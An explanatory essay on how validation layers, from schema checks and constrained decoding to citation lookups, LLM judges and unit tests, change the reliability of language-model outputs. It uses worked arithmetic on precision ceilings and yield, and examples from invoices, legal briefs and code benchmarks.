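# Can validation layers make systems built on language models trustworthy?

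## The argument, and the arithmetic of a checked system

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads a passage, such as a user's question, as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the passage, and the program repeats both steps until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours the most likely tokens. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely one, and the wording varies more as the temperature rises. No step in this loop checks the finished sentences against the facts, as the software engineer Jeffrey Snover stresses in *LLM Models Are Bullshit Engines*, and some of them are false.

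People who build products on language models therefore add a check, or validation layer, which is any procedure that accepts or rejects an output before someone uses it. It may be a format rule, a test suite, a vote among several answers, a proof checker, or a second model that judges the output. The generator is the model, or group of models, whose output the check examines. Aalto University's *Validation, Errors, and Fallbacks*, a lesson for programmers, describes the simplest version. When a response arrives, the program confirms that the request succeeded, that the expected fields are present and that the content is usable, and it follows a planned fallback if any of these fails. It remains an open question whether a generator and its checks together can be trustworthy when the generator alone is not.

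Snover built such a layer for his own project, which ran debates between AI characters and required each reply to use one of fifteen argumentative moves. The model kept inventing other moves, even after he listed the permitted ones in the prompt and then added an instruction to review the chosen move before answering. So he made the model return a structured record and wrote a small program to check whether the field for the move held one of the fifteen values. If it does not, the program finds the permitted move closest in meaning and substitutes it when the match is close enough; otherwise it asks the model again. Invented moves no longer get through, but the program does not check whether a reply actually makes the move named in its record.

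### Repeatable is not the same as correct

A language model can give wrong answers even when its output isn't sampled at random. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if known. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Setting the temperature to zero would stop the variation, because the sampler would return the model's most likely date each time. If that date were wrong, the system would repeat the error on every request, and a user who asked twice to check it would be falsely reassured.

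The cause lies earlier, in training. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model fitted to the distribution of human text will produce errors even if every training sentence is true. They show that the error rate in producing valid statements is at least roughly twice the error rate in telling valid statements from plausible false ones. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't tell the true ones from the false ones unless it has seen them often. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong before any later tuning.

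A model can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". Most benchmarks give no credit for that, so developers who optimise for benchmark scores end up rewarding guesses. Abstention also matters for a checked system, because a check that rejects an answer in effect abstains for the model.

### The sceptical argument

*In Large Language Models We Trust?*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, presents an engineering argument for doubting language models. Engineers trust a machine within a safe operating range. Chip makers measure error rates as they raise the clock speed, then warn customers not to exceed a certain speed. The column argues that nobody has found such a range for language models, and that no restriction on prompts seems likely to guarantee true answers. Outside confirmation is also hard to find, because the evidence visible on the internet was already in the training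 data.

Applied to validation layers, the argument is that a check removes only the errors it can detect. For most questions people care about, the available check is an incomplete test, a tired human reader or another language model, and each of these misses some errors. The missed errors are then treated as approved. A second check on the first also misses some errors. The system as a whole is therefore still fallible, and the errors that remain are the ones that look most like correct answers.

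Early experiments supported this argument well. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes tests in which GPT-4 had to colour graphs so that no two neighbouring points shared a colour. The model was no better at verifying colourings than at producing them. Letting it criticise its own work made the results worse, because it failed to recognise correct colourings it had found and moved on to wrong ones. GPT-4 is long out of date, so this result does not show what current models can do. But more recent measurements, discussed below, show that checks still throw away good answers.

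The sceptical conclusion that such a system is fallible is logically sound. But a system that errs once in five answers and one that errs once in 10³⁰ are both fallible, and the argument provides no way to distinguish them.

### The reply

Cryptographic software offers a working example of the second kind. It needs large primes and commonly finds them with the Miller–Rabin test, which makes random choices and can return a wrong answer. To test an odd number n, the program writes n − 1 as 2ʳd, with d odd. It picks a random base b, computes the remainder of bᵈ on division by n, and squares the result up to r − 1 times, taking the remainder each time. The number passes the round if the first remainder is 1 or n − 1, or if a later one is n − 1. A prime passes with every base, but a composite number passes with at most a quarter of them.

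For example, 91 is 7 × 13, and n − 1 is 2 × 45. With base 3, 3⁴⁵ leaves a remainder of 27 when divided by 91, so 91 fails the test and is certainly composite. With base 9 the remainder would have been 1 and 91 would have passed, so a single round can be wrong. The probability that k rounds with independently drawn bases are all wrong is at most 4⁻ᵏ. For fifty rounds that is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security — Prime number generation*, accepts random tests at that level of error.

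So randomness alone doesn't make a system untrustworthy. The primality test's guarantee depends on a theorem that covers every composite number, including one an attacker chose to defeat the test, and on the program choosing a new random base each time. Neither condition holds when we ask a language model the same question again. No theorem limits how often the model errs on a particular question, and if its most likely answer is wrong, asking again mostly produces more wrong answers.

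The idea can be applied to claims made by a model if the check makes the random choice. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the example of an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. A schedule with a conflict fails that check with probability at least 1/J, whatever arguments the model produces. Zhang and colleagues use per-check limits like this one to prove that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays at or below a level chosen in advance, however the model behaves. An average error rate from a benchmark is a much weaker guarantee, because it can be low even when one class of errors gets through every time.

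Someone still has to supply the per-check limit, and it may be weak. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, the organiser needs 459 random checks to reduce the chance of missing it below 1%. Reading all 100 would show whether there is a conflict, with less work. Random checks are more useful when each has a good chance of exposing an error, as a Miller–Rabin round does.

The other half of the reply concerns sound checks, which never accept an output that violates the property they test. Kambhampati and colleagues build their proposal, LLM-Modulo, around such checks. A language model proposes a plan, say for moving blocks or delivering packages, and a set of external programs called critics examines it. One critic, VAL, steps through the plan using a formal description of the available actions, including each action's required conditions and effects. If every critic that tests correctness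 accepts the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise, a controller gathers the problems the critics found and sends them back to the model, which tries again.

The plans are sound because of the critics. The model contributes only completeness, meaning the chance that a good plan is among its proposals. In trials that members of the same group reported in 2023, feedback from VAL over as many as 15 rounds raised success to 82% in a blocks domain and 70% in a logistics domain. When the experimenters disguised the names of the blocks and actions, success fell to about 10%. Those scores are specific to old models, but the effect of checking carries over. Every plan returned in the disguised domain had still passed VAL, so a poor generator reduced the number of answers without adding wrong ones.

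A weak language model lowers LLM-Modulo's yield, the share of requests for which the system releases an answer. The guarantee depends only on the trusted base, the parts that must work correctly for it to hold. Here those are VAL's code, the description of the actions, and the computer that runs them. The language model is outside the base unless someone uses it to help write the description, which the proposal allows as long as human experts approve the result. The guarantee is also relative to the specification, the exact statement of the property being tested. If the description omits that trucks need fuel, VAL will approve a delivery plan in which a truck runs out.

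Working engineers tend to make the reply by analogy. Snover points out that internet packets get lost or arrive out of order, and that another protocol, TCP, builds a reliable stream from them using sequence numbers, acknowledgements and retransmission. Disk arrays and error-correcting memory similarly compensate for faulty hardware. Rajpal (2023), in *Trust, but Verify*, made the same case for wrapping every model call in validation; her company, Guardrails AI, makes software that does this. The analogy is good but limited. A checksum can detect a damaged packet without anyone knowing what the packet means, and the sender still has the original to resend, but there is no stored copy of the right answer to a new question. Snover grants that it is much harder to describe how a language model fails than to describe a bad disk sector.

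The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Kambhampati is as severe about unaided models as any sceptic, and his optimism concerns the critics that check their output. People disagree about whether anyone can build, for a given use, a check that is sound or whose misses are rare and measurable. This is possible for planning problems with a formal description, but Kambhampati concedes in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that it is infeasible for tasks that depend on tacit knowledge, such as writing a good essay. He adds that the lack of a real verifier for such tasks makes it easier to mistake a language model for a competent verifier. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a survey of verification schemes, proposes testing any scheme by asking what ground truth its verdict rests on.

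### The arithmetic

Most checks in use are neither sound nor useless, so the argument about them has to be numerical. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the formula. Let p be the share of the generator's outputs that are correct, t the share of correct outputs that the check accepts (the true-accept rate), and f the share of wrong outputs that it accepts (the false-accept rate). Then a fraction a = tp of all outputs is correct and accepted, and a fraction f(1 − p) is wrong and accepted. The check accepts a share s = a + f(1 − p) of all outputs, and the share of accepted outputs that are correct is a/s.

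Now let the system retry. It draws outputs until the check accepts one, up to N tries, and withholds an answer if none passes. It releases a correct answer on the first try with probability a. To do so on the second, the check must reject the first output, so the probability is (1 − s)a; on the third it is (1 − s)²a, and so on. The sum of these terms is

success after N tries = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

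The factor on the right is the yield, the chance that the check accepts at least one output, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the precision ceiling, the share of accepted outputs that are correct. It does not depend on N, so more sampling against the same check cannot raise it. Iyengar proves the same formula for a system that draws all N outputs first and then picks at random among the accepted ones, so stopping at the first acceptance loses nothing.

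Suppose a check accepts 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. The table gives the results for four generators. Coverage is the probability that at least one attempt is correct, whether or not the check finds it.

| Correct outputs (p) | Share accepted (s) | Precision ceiling (a/s) | Correct release within 10 tries | Coverage after 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78.0% | 97.4% | 97.4% | over 99.9% |
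| 50% | 52.5% | 90.5% | 90.4% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 27.0% | 70.4% | 67.3% | 89.3% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 33.3% | 26.2% | 40.1% |

The reliability of checked answers still depends on the generator. A check multiplies the odds that an output is correct by t/f, here 9.5. For a good generator, starting odds of 4 to 1 become 38 to 1. For a weak one, odds of 1 to 4 become only 9.5 to 4, so about three in ten of the answers it releases are still wrong. Further checks would multiply the odds again by their own ratios if their errors were independent, but they rarely are. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives a worked example in which assuming independence across five checks understates the failure rate twentyfold.

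Retrying also raises the share of requests that get a wrong answer, which the ceiling does not show. With p at 20%, a single try releases a wrong answer on 8% of requests and withholds an answer on 73%. After ten tries, the system withholds an answer on only 4% of requests but releases a wrong one on 28%, because nearly a third of the answers it releases at this level of p are wrong.

For only one in 10,000 released answers to be wrong, 1 − a/s must be 0.0001, which gives f ≈ 0.0001 × tp/(1 − p). With t still at 0.95, a generator that is right 80% of the time needs a check that passes at most one in about 2,600 wrong outputs. The limit is one in about 42,000 for a generator that is right 20% of the time, and one in about 106 for one that is right 99% of the time. Improving the generator is therefore often the easier way to improve the system, provided that f stays the same. But f may change,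 because it depends on the errors the generator makes, and a better generator makes different ones. It is also difficult to show by testing that f is this small, because observing a rare acceptance takes a great many wrong outputs.

Measured values differ from 0.95 and 0.10 in both directions. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 models write executable checks for the work of AI agents. Depending on the model that wrote them, the checks accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. Combining the best figure from each range gives a precision ceiling of 98.7% for a generator that is right 80% of the time and 82.6% for one that is right 20% of the time, though this may overstate how well any single model performs. Both ceilings are higher than the table's because the strictest checks accept fewer wrong outputs than the 10% assumed there. However,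 even the most lenient model's checks rejected about three in ten valid solutions.

Language models acting as judges, by contrast, tend to be lenient. Iyengar tested eight of them on a set of competition mathematics problems and found that, on average, they accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. Such judges reject fewer correct answers than a strict check does, but a smaller share of what they accept is correct. At these average rates, that share is at most 88.0% when 80% of the answers being judged are correct, and at most 31.5% when 20% are.

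The formula assumes that attempts on a given task are independent and equally likely to succeed. The chance of success varies between tasks, however, which makes retrying less attractive than the table suggests. A generator that is right 98% of the time on half its tasks and 2% of the time on the rest averages 50%. With the same check, a single try per task gives 90.5% correct among the released answers, as in the table, but unlimited retries lower this to 58%. Easy tasks usually pass on the first try, while hard tasks are retried until an answer passes, and that answer is usually wrong.

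Something like this happens in practice. Iyengar used 10,000 recorded attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, at each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. The model solved an average problem 27% of the time. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have given 96% coverage. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. With enough attempts, coverage reached 98%, but the accuracy of a majority vote, which takes the most common answer as the right one, stayed near 43%. Nearly every problem had a correct answer among the attempts, and for more than half of them voting did not select it. Adding votes only makes the result more repeatable, because the most common answer becomes more certain to win.

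### Current models without a check

The starting point p has risen a great deal since then, which raises the question of how much checking the best models still need. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

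Repetition alone accounts for much of a drop like that. A model that is right 97% of the time on independent questions gets four in a row right 88.5% of the time. Users of an automated process get the lower kind of reliability, because the process runs many times and each failure counts.

These numbers do not give an error rate for ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a seed question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore leans towards known weak spots, but it does show that these include things no user would think to double-check. In every family, each of the five best models got at least one answer right in four attempts, so coverage was complete and they fell short only in consistency. A good check could in principle make up the whole shortfall. But 73% of the wrong answers, counted over all 18 models,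 involved visual perception, and it is hard to say what could soundly check the number of steaming mugs except another system that can see.

### What "trustworthy" will mean

An error rate alone cannot define trust, because a system can reach zero errors by releasing nothing. Checks written by GPT-5.6 Sol came close to this in *VerifierBench*. On tasks that require checking the state an agent has left behind, they accepted none of the attacks designed to fool them, but also only 23% of the valid solutions. Zhang and colleagues address this by certifying a review only if its chance of accepting a false claim stays below a ceiling and its chance of accepting a true claim from an honest model stays above a floor. These targets conflict, because extra rounds of questioning catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. If a true claim survives each round with probability 0.98, it survives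 twenty rounds only about two times in three.

The acceptable error rate also depends on how much harm each error does. If a service releases a million answers a day and one in 10,000 is wrong, it releases a hundred errors a day, which is tolerable when they are clumsy film recommendations but not when they are drug doses. We can infer little about one use from a limit established for another, because p, t and f all change with the task and with the people asking. The sceptics' demand for an operating range, a limit tied to a particular use, is therefore reasonable.

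A system is trustworthy, then, when someone can justify a limit on the rate and severity of the errors it releases, at a stated yield and for a stated use. The justification can be a proof or a measurement, but it must cover the generator and check that are actually running. Miller–Rabin meets this standard for generating cryptographic keys because the limit is proven and the test never rejects a prime.

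## Format checks and citation checks

Few applications have a theorem like the one behind Miller–Rabin, so most builders use small exact tests. A program can determine with certainty whether a reply is well-formed JSON, the text format in which much software exchanges records, or whether a quoted sentence occurs in a document. These tests take little compute, but each checks only a narrow property, which a false answer can also have.

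### How constrained decoding works

A schema specifies the names of a record's fields, the type of each value, and which fields must be present. Snover's program compared each finished reply with a list of permitted values. Constrained decoding applies the schema while the model generates a reply, by removing every token that would violate the schema.

The software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted text, and compiles the grammar into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks the progress of the text and what may come next. JSON records can contain other records to any depth, so the automaton must track which brackets are still open. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, does this with XGrammar, a component whose pushdown automaton keeps the open brackets on a stack.

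At each step of generation, the automaton picks out the tokens that the grammar permits next, and the software sets the probability of all the others to zero. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again, and the sampler draws from them. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the rule as

P_C(token) = P(token)/Z for a permitted token, and 0 for any other,

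where Z is the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens.

Suppose the schema requires a number for an invoice's total. The model gives 50% to a quotation mark, which would begin a piece of text, 30% to the digit 2, 15% to the digit 8, and 5% to the word "about". Only the digits are legal, so Z, the sum of their probabilities, is 0.45, and dividing by it gives 67% and 33%. The 2 is still twice as likely as the 8. If the true total begins with 8, the record will probably be wrong, though it will fit the schema with either digit.

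The guarantee of valid form has some exceptions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for this Claude feature, promises the right field types and no missing required fields, but warns that a reply may break the schema if the model refuses a request on safety grounds or reaches its length limit. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, says that a reply cut off at the limit is incomplete JSON even with the feature switched on. When OpenAI released its version in 2024, an employee quoted by the programmer Simon Willison said that failures become rarer but "more catastrophic", because a confused model can get stuck printing technically valid output.

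The method also can't handle some schemas. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports tests on 9,558 schemas from real software, of which popular implementations handled as few as half. Checking the finished text with an ordinary validator and feeding its error messages back to the model handled 95%, but took one to three extra seconds per schema. The gap exists partly because the grammars the method uses can't express some rules that relate distant parts of a record, such as a ban on duplicate entries in a list.

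### Whether the constraint changes the answer

Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding cannot reduce accuracy if the prompt and the model's reasoning stay fixed and the constraint permits the correct answer. The probability of that answer is then its old probability divided by the Z of each step, where Z is the total probability the model gave to the permitted tokens. No Z exceeds 1, so the probability can rise but not fall. In one experiment, models had to join the last letters of four words, and the constraint allowed only four-letter answers. Together with the format rule, this constraint raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 86.8% to 89.9%.

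The theorem counts an answer as correct only if it is in the required format, so it misses one way that masking can reduce accuracy. Masking works one token at a time and ignores what the model was about to write. For example, a model might write a total as 1,250.00 in free text. JSON numbers can't contain commas, but a comma after the 1 is legal if another field follows, because it ends the number. The mask then blocks the 250, and the record gives the total as 1.

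The theorem also doesn't apply when the constraint changes the reasoning. Many schemas cover the whole reply, so any reasoning has to go inside a field. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. In six models with downloadable weights, the request alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the format in a second step recovered most of the loss.

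*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite result. On 200 school mathematics problems, asking for JSON lowered scores little or not at all, but enforcing the grammar lowered them by 1.2 points on one model, 4.4 on another and 25.3 on the third, Llama-3.1-8B. The tests differ in their models, prompts and decoding software, so neither result is a general rule. The loss seems to depend on the combination of model and decoder, so a builder has to measure it on the system in use.

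Enforcing a format reduces accuracy most in very small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked a model with 1.5 billion parameters to turn requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid whether the format was requested or enforced, but enforcing it cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48%. Nearly all the errors under enforcement were wrong durations, such as a valid 180-minute entry for a requested 30-minute meeting.

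The newest models in these tests did better. Lee and colleagues found that three recent commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average when asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on mathematics when its decoder enforced XML, though it lost nothing with JSON. All three are small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones may well lose less.

Even when constrained decoding doesn't reduce accuracy, it stops format checks from revealing errors. A format check on free output can reveal them because wrong answers often break the format too. Once the decoder forces every output to pass, t and f are both 1, and passing is no evidence of correctness. In Ray's main experiment, when the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs were valid and 12.0% were both valid and correct, so about one accepted output in five was right. With enforcement, all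 outputs were valid and 11.0% were correct, or about one in nine. The number of usable answers hardly changed, but wrong answers in valid form rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of all outputs.

### An invoice with the wrong total

Schemas are commonly used in data extraction, which means copying facts from documents into records. Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, tested data extraction on synthetic invoices and complaints, for which they knew the correct values. Of the 1,194 records that passed the schema, their scoring program flagged 642, or 54%, as less than fully correct. These flags are candidates for human review, and some may be false alarms.

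Suppose a model reads an invoice for office furniture and returns this record:

| Item | Invoice | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 12 chairs at 85.00 | 1,020.00 | 1020.00 |
| 3 desks at 240.00 | 720.00 | 720.00 |
| Net amount | 1,740.00 | 1740.00 |
| Tax at 20% | 348.00 | 348.00 |
| Total | 2,088.00 | 2808.00 |

The model has swapped two digits in the total. The record still passes the schema check, which requires only that the total be a number. A one-line program that compares the total with the sum of net and tax, 2,088.00, rejects the record. This check has a false-accept rate of zero when exactly one of the three amounts is wrong.

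How the system responds to a failed check matters as much as the check itself. If it sends the record back with the message that net and tax do not add up to the total, the model may raise the tax to 1,068.00. The sum then works, but the record has two errors instead of one. A better program uses the other relations on the invoice. The two lines add up to the net amount, and the tax is 20% of it, so if only one number is wrong, it must be the total. The program can then calculate the correct total without calling the model again.

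*Validating Outputs*, a Cohere tutorial written with the Guardrails AI team, includes an example in which a retry loses information. The model extracts a patient's symptoms from a doctor's note about a rash on the face and hair, and the schema allows only one affected area from a list of four. The model first outputs "Face & Head", which the validator rejects. On the second try it outputs "Face", and the record passes, although the rejected output was more complete. The fault is in the specification, which has no way to record two areas.

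Arithmetic can't detect a record that is wrong but consistent. If the model had skipped the desks and worked out a net amount of 1,020.00, tax of 204.00 and a total of 1,224.00, every sum would be right. Catching that error takes a second source, such as the buyer's purchase order, which a program can look up by its number. The record and the order can also differ because the order is out of date or the supplier delivered only the chairs, but a clerk can still use the mismatch to find the invoice that needs reading.

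Real extraction systems still fail such checks regularly. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports that a commercial tool, LlamaExtractor, got 94% of fields right and passed 93% of consistency checks like the one above. The two figures measure different things. If the tool misspells the supplier's name, the field is wrong but the invoice still passes the check because its totals add up. An invoice whose totals were wrong when the supplier printed it fails even if the tool copies it perfectly.

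### Six layers on one extraction task

Builders often respond to such errors by adding more checks. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, published in November 2026, reports a benchmark of six reliability layers on data extraction. Voting and self-correction, in which a model reviews its own output, only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy. Deterministic checks, which apply fixed rules, did better than paid models. The quality of the first extraction limited how many correct records the pipeline could deliver.

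One would expect this pattern when every layer works from the same reading of the document. If the model misreads a smudged 3 as an 8 nearly every time, a vote confirms the 8. If the readings split evenly, the vote shows that the field is doubtful but not what it should contain, so the system can only withhold the record.

Adding layers can make matters worse by reducing yield. If the first extraction gets 900 of 1,000 invoices right, even a perfect filter can release no more than those 900. If each layer also rejects 5% of correct records, independently of the others, 855 correct records remain after one layer and about 660 after six. The released records may be more accurate, but people have to process over a third of the invoices by hand. Reporting only the accuracy of released records hides this extra work, which is why InfoQ recommends tracking yield.

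The alternative is to give the model less to do. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype for summarising industrial logs. The prototype's outputs were all valid JSON, but none met the data contract, the fuller set of rules that the receiving software relied on. The engineers then worked out which fields needed judgment. In the new design, ordinary software builds each record from the original log entry. The model only assigns each entry a section and a classification, which it attaches to the entry's identifier.

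Compliance with the schema rose from 0% to 100%. This figure again measures form. The model can still misclassify an entry, but it can no longer alter a field that software copies directly. The same approach suits the invoice, because a company that already has a supplier's bank details has no reason to let a model generate them. Unlike a check, a lookup removes an opportunity for error without rejecting anything, so it doesn't reduce yield.

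### Citations: existence and support

If a language model writes a legal argument that cites and quotes a court decision, a program can look up the citation in a database and check whether the case exists, the names and date match, and the quoted words appear in the text. These questions have exact answers, and a second language model is a poor tool for checking them because it may accept an invented case that looks plausible.

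A program that looks for exact matches must still ignore differences in line breaks and quotation marks. If its database lacks some decisions, it will fail to find real cases, so a missing entry should count as unresolved and a person should look for the case elsewhere. Within those limits, the check reliably catches invented cases.

Checking that a quotation appears in the cited source can't establish that the source supports the claim. A decision might read, "The landlord argues that the notice was sufficient. We disagree." A brief could quote "the notice was sufficient" and cite the right page. The case exists and the words match, but the court held the opposite. A quotation can also fail to support a claim because it comes from a dissenting judge or from a decision that a later court has overruled. Shapiro and colleagues list real quotations that do not support the answer among the failures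 that software accepts silently.

Tools that search a database of real decisions before answering cite fewer invented cases, but the real decisions they cite may not support their answers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and published the results as *Hallucination-Free?* in 2025. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. By that measure, the products hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of queries. Vendors have had more than two years to change the products since the tests, so these rates may not describe the current versions.

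In a newer test on a related task, Shapiro and colleagues also had models answer questions about synthetic company policies and quote evidence for their answers. Their program flagged 370 of the 609 answers that passed the schema, or 61%, for review. As with the invoices, nobody had confirmed that the flagged answers were wrong, and the flagged faults included omissions as well as unsupported claims. The result is not an error rate for legal research, but it suggests that even when a schema requires quotations, someone or something still has to check what they prove.

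Once software has confirmed the source and found the passage, a reader only has to judge whether the passage supports the sentence. This is a smaller task than reviewing a whole brief, and two readers who disagree can point to the words in dispute. Lawyers and language models can both still get this judgment wrong, so their error rates need measuring.

### Why the human reviewer failed

Legal practice already has a human check, because lawyers are responsible for what they submit to the court, but invented cases have still reached judges. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware brief containing AI-invented authorities. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third was local counsel, who handles a case locally for a team based elsewhere.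 He told the court that he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

His explanation points to a weakness in final reviews. By then no time is left for checking before the deadline, and the reviewer can assume that colleagues have already done it. If three reviewers each independently missed one false citation in ten, only one in a thousand would get past all three. But if each relies on the others to have opened the cases, the three reviews may catch no more than one would, and possibly nothing.

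A single rushed filing doesn't explain every case, however. In Massachusetts, a federal judge found "inaccurate and fictitious" citations and holdings (what a court decided) in three filings by one lawyer, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. The judge barred him from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs. A database search exposes a fictitious case, but someone has to read a real case to discover that a brief misstates its holding.

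A more likely common cause is how reviewers read. An invented citation has party names, a volume, a page and a year, all in the usual order, and the sentence before it states a plausible rule of law. A lawyer who reads the brief carefully but doesn't open the cases checks only its form. The false-accept rate of such a review is close to 1 for invented cases, however experienced the lawyer is, because nothing on the page shows that the case doesn't exist.

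People who look up the cited cases can find the errors. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case, and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI. An opponent has a strong motive to look for errors and no reason to trust the author. But relying on opponents shifts the work of checking onto them, and the checking happens only after the court has received the document.

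A firm can divide the work better by having software check that citations exist before a lawyer judges whether they support their claims. The software needs only minutes, while the lawyer's review of a 40-citation brief would take almost seven hours at ten minutes per citation. The firm can also measure how well its reviewers do by planting false citations in practice briefs and counting how many they miss.

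## Unit tests on AI-written code

A computer can run code and record what it does, which it can't do with an invoice or a legal brief. A unit test is a small program that calls a piece of code with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A system can check model-written code with a set of these tests, called a test suite, and accept a program only if it passes them all. Each comparison is exact, but it covers only an input that someone thought of. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a suite may try ten of them, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs.

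*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a widely used web framework. Django's developers wanted to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, a named setting that must be text. Their own fix converts the password to text first, but the original test tried only "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches (sets of code edits) written by AI agents left out the conversion and still passed, though they would fail on a password stored as a number. The request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, never mentioned numeric passwords, so one could object to counting these patches as wrong. Disputes of this kind affect many of the error rates below.

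The case comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, an agent edits a project's code to fix a reported bug or make a requested change, and the task counts as solved if the patch passes the project's tests. The developers wrote those tests to confirm their own fix, so the tests may not distinguish other correct patches from wrong ones. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

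### Many attempts against one test suite

In 2024, tests looked like a cheap way to make weak models useful. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also solved more issues than one with GPT-4o and cost less than a third as much.

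These coding results count a problem as solved when an attempt passes the tests. The tests are both the check and the standard for correctness, so a wrong program that passes is counted as a success. Brown and colleagues found other faults in the tests. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had flaky tests, which can give different results for the same program. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 35 of 122 problems came with supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests.

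In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. They used the original tests as the check, and determined which programs were correct using HumanEval+ and MBPP+, much larger test suites that other researchers had written for the same exercises.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several weak models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single unchecked attempt, so no number of retries could close the gap. Stroebl and colleagues also scored the results, giving one point for a correct program and subtracting a penalty for a wrong one. Even when they ignored the cost of computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero for a weak model with a high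 penalty.

### A better generator and the same tests

In October 2026, Iyengar revisited the question with more models and measured the tests' false-accept rate. The study reuses published samples from 17 models on HumanEval and ten on MBPP, and again treats the larger test suites as ground truth. For CodeContests, Iyengar ran 80,403 distinct programs from three models, using each problem's public tests as the check and its complete tests as ground truth.

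As the precision ceiling implies, success levelled off below coverage. The false-accept rate also depended strongly on the generator. HumanEval's tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. More accurate models tended to have higher false-accept rates. Across the 17 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and false-accept rate was 0.97, where 1 means identical orders. The correlation on MBPP was 0.95, and the three models on CodeContests followed the same pattern.

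This is probably because better models make subtler mistakes. When a weak model writes a wrong program, it often crashes or fails on an ordinary input, which any test would reveal. A strong model's wrong program handles ordinary inputs but fails on cases the tests may not include, such as an empty list or a negative number.

The larger suites are also imperfect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that MBPP's original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that the extended tests rejected, but only about half of these accepted programs proved wrong on inspection. Iyengar's rates may therefore be too high. But even if half of GPT-4o's false accepts on HumanEval were correct programs, its rate would still be about ten times Vicuna's.

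Iyengar describes the finding as a replication of the 2024 work, which is confusing because Stroebl and colleagues found more errors among the accepted programs of weaker models. Both findings can be true because Stroebl and colleagues divided the number of wrong programs that passed by the number of all programs that passed, while Iyengar divided it by the number of all wrong programs.

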